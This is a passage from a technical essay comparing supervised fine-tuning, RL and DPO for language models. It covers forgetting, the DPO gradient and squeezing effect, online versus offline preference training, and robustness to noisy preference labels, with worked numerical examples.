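Shenfeld and colleagues prove an idealised version of this. Let $S$ be the set of correct responses. If one samples from $p_0$ and keeps only the correct responses, the result is the distribution $p_0(\cdot \mid S)$, in which correct responses keep their original proportions. Any other distribution $q$ that contains only correct responses satisfies

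$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid S)\bigr) - \ln p_0(S)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first term on the right is zero only when $q$ equals $p_0(\cdot \mid S)$. Keeping only the correct samples is therefore the smallest change that gives perfect accuracy. They show that RL that repeats this step converges to the nearest perfect solution, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The proof also measures the divergence in the opposite direction from $D$, averaging over the new model's responses instead of the old model's. In their experiments, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

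The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. They covered dozens of models trained with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping other skills under SFT and RL. Six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and a coding test, measured forgetting. Models trained with RL learned each task with almost no loss on these benchmarks. SFT caused large losses, especially in the mathematics experiments, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

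Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of divergence more precisely on a small image classifier, because they could run it thousands of times. They first trained the network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Many labellings were therefore equally good, as with formulas A and B. Finally, they measured how much the network had forgotten about clothing.

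The divergence $D$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. The size of the weight changes explained 34–58%, depending on the measure used, and changes in the network's activations explained 52–55%. For the language models, $D$ explained 71%, which is a clear relationship, though other causes may also contribute.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test directly whether RL itself matters. They worked out which correct labels would move the network least, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL, much as it did for the language models of Hou and colleagues.

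To see whether RL forgets less because it uses the model's own responses or because it learns from wrong ones, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the model being trained | "1–0 Reinforce": little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Responses from other models | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO, a preference-based method: much forgetting |

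The source of the responses had a large effect, much larger than that of learning from wrong responses, which made little difference. The first method amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new samples at every step. Its success suggests developers can get much of RL's protection against forgetting from a simple loss, if the model can already solve some of the problems.

Huan and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this account. On instruction-following prompts, their SFT model without long reasoning diverged from the base model by 0.283, compared with 0.019 for their RL model.

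Divergence alone cannot explain what happens to other skills, however. The eight-epoch model in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* must have moved a long way from a base model that answered science questions in 1,000 tokens, yet it got better at science, coding and, eventually, following instructions. A large change can therefore help on other tasks as well as on the new one, but $D$ penalises every departure from the old responses, whether the new habit is helpful or harmful. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they cannot explain why a large shift on one task disrupts others.

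Their SFT runs lasted only one or two epochs, and the mathematics demonstrations were long traces from DeepSeek-R1. Part of the drop in other skills may therefore be the temporary dip. Nobody has tested whether more training would have reduced the drop, and a 3-billion-parameter model may be too small to recover fully.

### An early peak or an early dip?

Jin and colleagues found that accuracy under a changed rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, whereas the mathematics models got worse early and then improved. In one example from an earlier paper by the same group, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), accuracy peaked about a fifth of the way through training. By that point, Qwen3-14B-Base's scores had already passed their lowest point and were rising.

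In the card game, more training strengthens the habit of counting a king as 10, which is an error under the test's rule. By contrast, nothing in the mathematics traces conflicts with what a science or coding question requires. Learning to check a step and finish an answer helps in all three subjects, so more training keeps improving results until the model overfits.

The demonstrations also differ in how hard they are to learn. A model can learn the form of a short formula in a few updates, so performance rises early. The form of a long trace is harder to imitate well, and a model that has only half learned it writes rambling responses with no answer, so performance dips at first.

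How much a model's other skills can decline depends on how strong they were before fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B-Base began with fairly good scores in science and instruction following, which could fall, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base began at 1.3% on GPQA and could hardly get worse. An instruction-tuned model starts with more polished behaviour than either, and gains in reasoning may not make up for losing it.

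Both patterns can occur in one run. With the doubled, constant learning rate, Qwen3-14B-Base's performance dipped in the first epoch, recovered, peaked around the fourth and then declined. Stopping after one epoch would have shown forgetting, stopping after four would have shown transfer, and comparing the fourth epoch with the sixteenth would have shown an early peak.

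## What does preference-based training learn that supervised fine-tuning does not?

A preference pair can mark a response as one to avoid, which plain SFT cannot do. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. RLHF uses such pairs to fit a reward model, whereas DPO trains the language model on them directly.

### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one score instead of token probabilities. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one response over the other:

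$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If the reward model gives two summaries scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that people choose the first is 73%. Training minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss for predicting the winner, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the summary people chose, over all the pairs.

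The RL stage then maximises the average score of the language model's own responses, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model after SFT. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, give the standard form, here with $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

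The penalty stops the model from drifting towards unusual text that the reward model scores too highly. For a single prompt, the best possible distribution is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best distribution is 0.54, 0.13 and 0.33. With $\beta = 0.1$, practically all the probability goes to the first response.

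### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model by solving this formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the trained model in place of $p^*$ and inserting the result into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

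$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\bigl(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\bigr), \qquad \Delta = \ln p(y^+ \mid x) - \ln p(y^- \mid x)$$

The margin $\Delta_\theta$ comes from the model in training and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ from the fixed reference model. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses grows beyond the gap in the reference model. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta w \bigl[\nabla \ln p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \ln p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\bigr], \qquad w = \sigma\bigl(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

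The SFT gradient for the preferred response is $-\nabla \ln p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$. A DPO step is therefore an SFT step on the preferred response plus a reversed SFT step on the rejected one, both multiplied by $\beta w$. The weight $w$ starts at 0.5, when the model equals its reference, and shrinks towards zero as the margin widens.

In DPO, if both responses in a pair open with the same words, those words contribute identical terms to the two log-probabilities, and the terms cancel. DPO therefore does not train the model to write those words, whereas SFT trains on every token of a demonstration. This makes preference pairs a poor way to teach what good and bad responses have in common, though they do teach what makes one response better than another.

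Measuring progress against the reference model can also weaken training too early. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the reference model gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the preferred one ($\Delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$), and training has reduced that ratio to 2.7 ($\Delta_\theta = -1$). With $\beta = 1$, the weight has already dropped to 0.12, although the model is still more likely to write the rejected response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight would be 0.45, so the problem is mild for a gap this small, but gaps between long responses can be far larger. To fix this, Yuan and colleagues set $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ to zero whenever it is negative, and report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks.

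### Probability for a response that nobody judged

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three possible responses to show how differently the two losses treat the rest of the distribution. Someone preferred the first response to the second, and nobody judged the third.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
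| SFT at zero loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO at zero loss, one solution | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

SFT reaches zero loss only when the preferred response has all the probability. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, so it approaches zero as the rejected response's probability vanishes, as long as the preferred response keeps some probability. This can happen even if the preferred response becomes less likely than it was in the reference model.

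The DPO solution in the table is one of many. Probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 also give zero loss, as do 0.375, 0 and 0.625, which remove the rejected response and keep the other two in their original proportions. All these solutions have the same loss, so the one the model reaches depends on the path that training takes.

Whether the extra probability helps depends on how good the third response is. Yin and colleagues propose that SFT is enough when a response can be verifiably optimal, as with code that passes its tests. When a better solution than the preferred one may exist, as with fast code, they expect SFT followed by DPO to do best. They report that experiments on six coding tasks supported both predictions. However, the example itself is a weak argument for either prediction. Many different programs can pass the same tests, so the third response may be as correct as the first. And although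 they describe DPO as exploring better solutions, its loss does not check whether the third response is better, so DPO helps with fast code only if the model already tends to write it.

### The squeezing effect

Training a model to make one response less likely can also lower the probability of responses it was meant to make more likely. An SFT gradient step lowers the logit of every token except the target in proportion to that token's probability. Reversing the step raises those logits instead, and the tokens that were already likely gain the most.

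In this example, four tokens, A to D, start with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The table shows the effect of one large reversed step, in which each logit moves by the full size of its gradient.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After pushing down D | 0.806 | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| After pushing down A | 0.596 | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.023 |

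Pushing down token D, which had a probability of only 0.02, raises A by more than 0.10, and most of that gain comes from B and C. Pushing down A, the most likely token, raises all the others. Ren and Sutherland call the first outcome the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that a reversed step always lowers the rejected option and raises the most likely of the others. The remaining options can rise or fall, but they tend to lose more probability when the distribution is sharply peaked and when the rejected option was already unlikely.

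Unlike an SFT step, the reversed step also doesn't shrink by itself, because the push on a rejected token grows towards its maximum as the token becomes less likely. Only the weight $w$ reduces this push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a 2025 paper on models that process images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model would hardly ever write. The loss on a pair containing such a response is small, but the push on the response can remain disproportionately large.

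DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred response. If B is the preferred token and D the rejected one at the same position, the two pushes cancel for A and C, and B is certain to become more likely. But once two responses differ by a word, their later tokens have different contexts. The reversed steps on later tokens of the rejected response then have no matching push at the same position, and part of their effect spreads to other responses through the shared weights. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in full responses than in their proof.

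Their experiments with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters show the expected pattern. During DPO, the gap between preferred and rejected responses kept widening, as intended, but both became less likely, as did every rephrasing they tracked. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the most likely token after each prefix of the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than SFT had raised the probability of its own training responses. These tokens need not form sensible text. The researchers suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

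Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. This is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good response, but it can also move to a worse one. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on Gemma-2B-IT, a small assistant, using harmful requests. After DPO, its refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 77.0% on the training requests and from 72.3% to 70.8% on new ones. All the rates for new requests are consistent with a test of 65 requests, so the second drop could be one fewer refusal.

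### Ways to limit the squeeze

The numerical example suggests that rejecting only responses the model is fairly likely to write would reduce the problem. Pairs sampled from the model itself usually meet this condition, which Ren and Sutherland offer as one reason why DPO works better with on-policy data. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because it also appeared in the Gemma experiment, which used on-policy pairs.

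They also tried making the rejected responses more likely before DPO, by including both responses of each pair in SFT. Before DPO, the resulting model won only 47% of comparisons with a model that had ordinary SFT. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The squeeze was also weaker, since other responses lost probability more slowly. After six epochs, its win rate with Claude had fallen to 54%, so the benefit depends on the judge and the length of training.

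Adding an SFT term acts directly on the preferred response. In the three-response example, any fixed amount of SFT loss rules out the solution of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, because only a probability of 1 for the preferred response brings the combined loss to zero. Yin and colleagues vary the mixture during training:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the response's tokens. The SFT term dominates while the preferred response is unlikely, and the DPO term dominates as it becomes likely. If DPO then lowers the response's probability, the SFT term grows again. They report that this matched or outperformed both SFT and SFT followed by DPO on their six tasks. The SFT term also limits how much DPO can gain by moving probability to a better response that is missing from the data.

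Other remedies do not change the form of the loss. Razin and colleagues use a score based on the model's embeddings to filter out pairs that are likely to cause displacement. Luo and colleagues compute each gradient after slightly shifting the output layer's weights in the direction that increases the loss, which adds only 2–3% to training time. In the Gemma experiment, this gradient change raised the refusal rate on new requests from DPO's 70.8% to 75.4%. Filtering out half the pairs raised it to 78.5%, and combining the two methods raised it to 87.7%. In ordinary dialogue, the gradient change raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the human-preferred response from 56.4% to 60.5%.

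### Why a reward model can help without adding information

DPO and the older method, which first trains a reward model, start from the same comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why the older method so often works better. A reward model fitted to a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling new responses adds no such information either, because the reward model judges them, not a person. This argument would not apply if a program ran tests on new code, because the test results would be new information.

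They also prove that the two routes reach the same solution if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. The derivation of DPO shows why, since it only rewrites the reward in terms of the language model's probabilities.

In practice the routes gave different results. The experiments used Pythia models, summaries of Reddit posts and GPT-4o as the judge. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. Online DPO sampled 25 summaries per post from the current language model, scored them with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, and trained on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same loss, settings and number of steps. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions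 of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

They considered five explanations and found none sufficient:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it as the whole answer |
|---|---|
| A model's own samples are valuable in themselves | The labels come from a reward model that learned from the old pairs, so they add no information |
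| Offline training fails to stay close to the reference model | Both versions used the same penalty and the gap remained |
| More samples make the best solution easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of online examples hardly raised the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | An online round still improved the offline model when all the pairs came from one SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They do, but they also predict preferences better on familiar data, which itself needs explaining |

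The proposed explanation is that judging is often easier than generating. In the card game, anyone can check that (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is 24, but finding the formula requires a search. A simple judge can be learned from fewer examples, and RL can then find responses that the judge scores highly. DPO has to learn the generator directly from the same number of comparisons.

This seems to conflict with the proof that a language model's probabilities can express the same rewards. The two forms are equivalent, but one can be much harder to learn. Leaving out the reference model, the probability that the best model gives to the next token $a$ after a partial response $s$ satisfies

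$$p(a \mid s) \propto \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

To choose the first number of a formula well, the model must already account for the summed value of all the formulas that could follow, while a judge only has to score the finished one.

If this explanation is right, the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues ran two tests of this. With two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, an online round improved the offline model's win rate by about one point at most. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. The online round brought no improvement, although another epoch of offline DPO still helped a little, so the model had not already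 reached the maximum.

When all the pairs came from the SFT model, online DPO starting from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. Part of the usual gap may therefore come from training on responses that the model is likely to write, as the squeezing effect would suggest. But this cannot easily explain the ROUGE-L result, because those pairs also came from the model's own samples, and an online round that helped with the ordinary judge did not help with ROUGE-L. The evidence for easier judging is good, though nearly all of it comes from summarisation with one family of models.

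### Direct comparisons with SFT

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but gave less varied responses. The loss of variety is unsurprising, since RL moves probability towards responses the reward model scores highly. The better generalisation is harder to attribute to the objective, because RLHF also trains on the model's own responses. Later comparisons of SFT with RL on verifiable rewards found that training on the model's own responses could explain most of a similar gap in generalisation.

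*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) examines how a developer with a limited budget for data should divide it between SFT and preference training. It reports more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on Llama and Qwen base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with totals of 100 to 20,000 examples split between SFT and DPO. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, results improved as the share of preference pairs rose, provided that some examples were still used for SFT. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

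DPO without any SFT did badly in mathematics, even with 10,000 pairs. The researchers read 50 responses and found that the base model often gave a bare answer when the prompt asked for steps in a set format. DPO encouraged some reasoning but did not teach the format. Spending 10% of the budget on SFT first solved this, and they report gains of 15–20% on tests such as GSM8K from this kind of change. They attribute the failure to DPO's penalty for moving away from the base model, and lowering $\beta$ helped slightly. The cancellation in the DPO gradient may be another cause, since it leaves little net gradient to reinforce a format that both responses share. Adding SFT brought more gradual gains in instruction following.

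These results count one demonstration as equal to one preference pair, although a pair contains two responses and so more text. The costs can also differ. GPT-4o produced a mathematics demonstration for $0.0023 and a preference judgement for $0.0011, while published estimates for human work are $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a judgement. Spending most of a large budget on preference pairs remained better under most of the price ratios tested. In mathematics, though, even the best split of the budget was only modestly better than SFT alone.

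On a task with only two possible answers, the difference between the methods nearly disappears. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 on the full set of Quora question pairs, with the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong one as the rejected response:

| Training | Best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

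The best combination beat SFT by 0.18 points, or about 73 of the 40,430 held-out pairs. Each score comes from the best epoch of a single run, chosen on the same held-out data, so the ranking could easily change with another random seed. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter made a larger difference, about two points for SFT.

The near tie makes sense mathematically. If $p$ is the probability of the correct label, the other label has probability $1-p$. Without the reference model and with $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is

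$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(\ln p - \ln(1-p)\bigr) = -\ln p$$

which is exactly the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used $\beta = 0.2$, which changes how much each example counts but still pushes every example in the same direction as SFT does. There is no third answer to receive the probability, so widening the gap between the two labels always makes the correct one more likely.

They also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, a task with many possible responses, where DPO could in principle have taught something new. They used the original lines as the preferred responses and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. The two smaller sets, of 97 and 65 pairs, raised the overlap with Shakespeare's text by only 0.19 and 0.28 points on a score of about 42. Scores from the same SFT model typically varied by 0.28 points between random seeds. A larger set of 325 pairs, built from only 65 poems,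 never improved on SFT.

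## Does preference-based training cope better with noise and overfitting?

Preference data contains mistakes too. If an annotator picks the worse of two summaries, DPO makes that summary more likely and the better one less likely. Random flips affect DPO much as wrong labels affect SFT on a task with two answers. But DPO amplifies whatever most of the labels favour, and with long training it can increase the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair without limit.

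### The best margin when some pairs are flipped

Suppose a model sees many pairs that it cannot tell apart, in which the same kind of response is always truly better. Annotators get a share $e$ of the pairs the wrong way round. Let $m = \beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$ be the reward margin in favour of the better response. The average DPO loss is then

$$L(m) = -(1-e)\ln\sigma(m) - e\ln\sigma(-m)$$

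Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$, so the loss is lowest at

$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, the best margin is 1.39, the same as for flipped sentiment labels in SFT. At this margin, a correct pair has a gradient weight of 0.2 and a flipped pair has a weight of 0.8, so four correct pairs balance one flipped pair. The weight of a flipped pair increases as the model becomes more confident in the right order.

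The same margin produces different behaviour in the two methods. In SFT, a margin of 1.39 means that the model samples the wrong label 20% of the time. In DPO, the margin includes the factor $\beta$, so training multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by $((1-e)/e)^{1/\beta}$. With $e = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is $4^{10}$, or about a million. If the reference model wrote both responses equally often, the trained model would almost never write the worse one.

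DPO amplifies a mistaken majority in the same way. If 60% of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the ratio shifts towards the wrong answer by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

### Margins without a limit

Most preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair. Once a model can tell the pairs apart, each pair looks like a unanimous preference, and the best margin in favour of the recorded label is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best model then gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. A few extra judgements per pair help only a little. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time,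 and the preference will again look unanimous.

A separate reward model may offer some protection against overfitting. Its ideal scores would also be infinite, but developers usually regularise it, so it underfits and its scores stay finite. The penalty in the RL stage can then keep the language model close to its reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest this as a reason why RLHF may be more robust than DPO in practice.

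Their own remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), starts from a different goal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO maximise the log-odds that a response wins a comparison, so raising its chance from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the chance itself. Its loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The best margin is now 0.5 for a single pair and $0.5 - e$ for many similar pairs with flip rate $e$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.5 changes the ratio of probabilities by a large but finite factor of about 148. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a test on a synthetic choice problem in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

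IPO limits only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a model can minimise the IPO loss and still move probability to a response that appears in no comparison. If the reference model assigns zero probability to that response, the divergence from the reference model has no upper bound.

### How performance falls as noise increases

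*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects estimates of how often preference labels are wrong. On one benchmark, crowd workers chose wrongly in 19–37% of cases, and AI judges and reward models had similar error rates on many tasks. Some of the labels counted as wrong probably reflect reasonable disagreement about responses of similar quality.

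They then measured the damage on T5-Large, an older model with 770 million parameters. After SFT, the model wrote pairs of Reddit summaries or dialogue replies. An 11-billion-parameter reward model, treated as the ground truth, labelled the pairs. The researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels and later used the same reward model to compare the DPO model's responses with the SFT model's.

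Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved on the SFT model at 45% noise, and made it worse only when the labels were random.

The best margin cannot explain this shape, because it shrinks fastest when noise is low. A majority vote among similar examples fits better, because it is almost always right when 20% of labels are flipped but often wrong at 40%. The model's ranking can therefore stay correct while its margin shrinks, until flipped labels outnumber correct ones in many groups of similar examples.

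Gao and colleagues tested random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and random errors in the reward model's scores. At the same noise rate, all three did similar damage. Raising $\beta$ did not help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made results worse. Removing pairs with less than 80% confidence improved results except when the flips were random, but it discarded over half the data. However, they calculated confidence from the same reward model that defined the correct preferences, and a developer would not have that model.

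### A guarantee for well-separated preferences

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived conditions under which preference training should tolerate noise. They considered two kinds. In mislabelled data, every pair has the same chance $\epsilon$ of being flipped. In uncertain data, the chance of a flip depends on how close the responses are in quality:

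$$P(\text{correct label}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(x,y^+) - r^*(x,y^-)}{\omega}\right)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, and a larger $\omega$ brings the labels closer to random guesses.

Their theory covers a simple task with two possible response tokens, where the right one depends on which of two groups a prompt belongs to. It assumes that the model's internal representations of each group cluster around one direction, and that the two directions are far enough apart. It also covers only the early part of training, before the loss has fallen far. Under these conditions, if

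$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the size of the representation, $\gamma$ measures how tightly each group clusters, and $c$ is a constant. With tight clusters and enough data, errors stay near zero until the flip rate approaches one half. With looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\epsilon)^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. Going from 20% to 40% flips multiplies that requirement by nine. The guarantee does not cover long training, when a model can memorise individual pairs and margins can grow without limit.

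They tested the prediction by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that express a particular attitude. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, gives no gradient once the margin $m$ exceeds 1. The flip rate ranged from 0% to 50%, and each result averages ten runs. With all three losses, accuracy held up to higher flip rates for the attitude whose two groups were further apart in the model's representations. For the less separated attitude, accuracy soon began to fall roughly linearly as the flip rate rose.

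The results depended on the model as well as the data. An instruction-tuned version of the 8B model separated the groups best and tolerated the most noise, while a 3B model did worst on both. However, the distance between the groups' average representations was only about 5 for one attitude and 18 for the other, while a typical representation had a length of about 140. If these figures are on the same scale, the angles between the averages are small, and the formal guarantee may not apply even though the trend matches the theory.

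Accuracy here means ranking two given responses correctly. A model can do this and still write worse text, because DPO can widen the gap between two responses while making both less likely.

### Losses that allow for flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compared two ways of building a known flip rate into the loss. Let $L$ be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $L'$ the loss with the labels swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier method, mixes the two, while their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts one from the other:

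$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-e)L + eL', \qquad L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)L - eL'}{1-2e}$$

The subtraction cancels the effect of random flips on average. If $L$ now stands for the loss with the true labels, a pair contributes the formula above with probability $1-e$, and with probability $e$ it contributes the same formula with $L$ and $L'$ exchanged. On average, the $L'$ terms cancel, and $L$ has the coefficient $((1-e)^2 - e^2)/(1-2e) = 1$. However, the subtraction also makes the estimate noisier. According to their theory, rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean data.

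The following margins come from minimising each loss with a flip rate of 20%, assuming that the same kind of response is always truly better:

| Loss | Best margin, many similar pairs | Best margin, one memorised pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.39 | No limit |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | No limit | No limit |
| IPO | 0.30 | 0.50 |

No loss in the table solves both problems. cDPO and IPO limit the damage from memorising a flipped label, but they also weaken the training signal from correct labels. rDPO recovers the clean-label gradient on average, but it gives every pair a larger gradient weight than DPO does, including the flipped pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, this weight never falls below one third, so many passes over the same data could be risky.

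Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored 0.99, as high as DPO trained on clean data. On the same noisy data, SLiC scored 0.90, DPO 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. The run made only 1.6 passes through the data, so the model had little chance to memorise the flipped labels, which favoured rDPO.

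In the same experiment, RLHF scored 0.78 with the flipped labels, below DPO, so the result does not support the idea that a reward model protects against noise. RLHF's score rose to 0.94 when the researchers trained the reward model with the corrected loss.

A single flip rate is unrealistic if annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own rate and multiplies the DPO gradient by

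$$\frac{(1-2e)p}{(1-2e)p + e}$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability that the recorded label is right. With $e = 0.2$, the factor is 0.73 when the model strongly agrees with the label ($p = 0.9$) and 0.23 when it strongly disagrees ($p = 0.1$). Suspicious labels therefore count for less, but so do correct labels that contradict the model's mistakes.

DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, needs an estimated probability $q$ that the first response is better, such as the share of several judges who chose it. The loss then uses the least favourable probability within a set range:

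$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

The sign is whichever contradicts the model, $\rho$ sets the width of the range, and the result stays between 0 and 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, a 90% preference gives a best margin of 1.42 instead of DPO's 2.20, and a 60% preference gives a best margin of zero. If each pair has a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the range has zero width, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. It therefore doesn't protect against a flipped label from a single annotator unless a developer first softens the labels.

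The results are mixed. On a general instruction dataset with 30% of the preference labels flipped, DPO won 28.2% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 27.0–27.8%, which contradicts the paper's claim that DPO-PRO was ahead at every noise level. DPO-PRO did lead at 60%, but at that level most labels favour the worse response, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage. In a second task, writing reward functions for a public health programme, DPO-PRO won 63.9% with 30% noise but only 35.3% without it. Noise should not help that much, so these scores probably vary a lot between runs.

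### Robust or merely insensitive?

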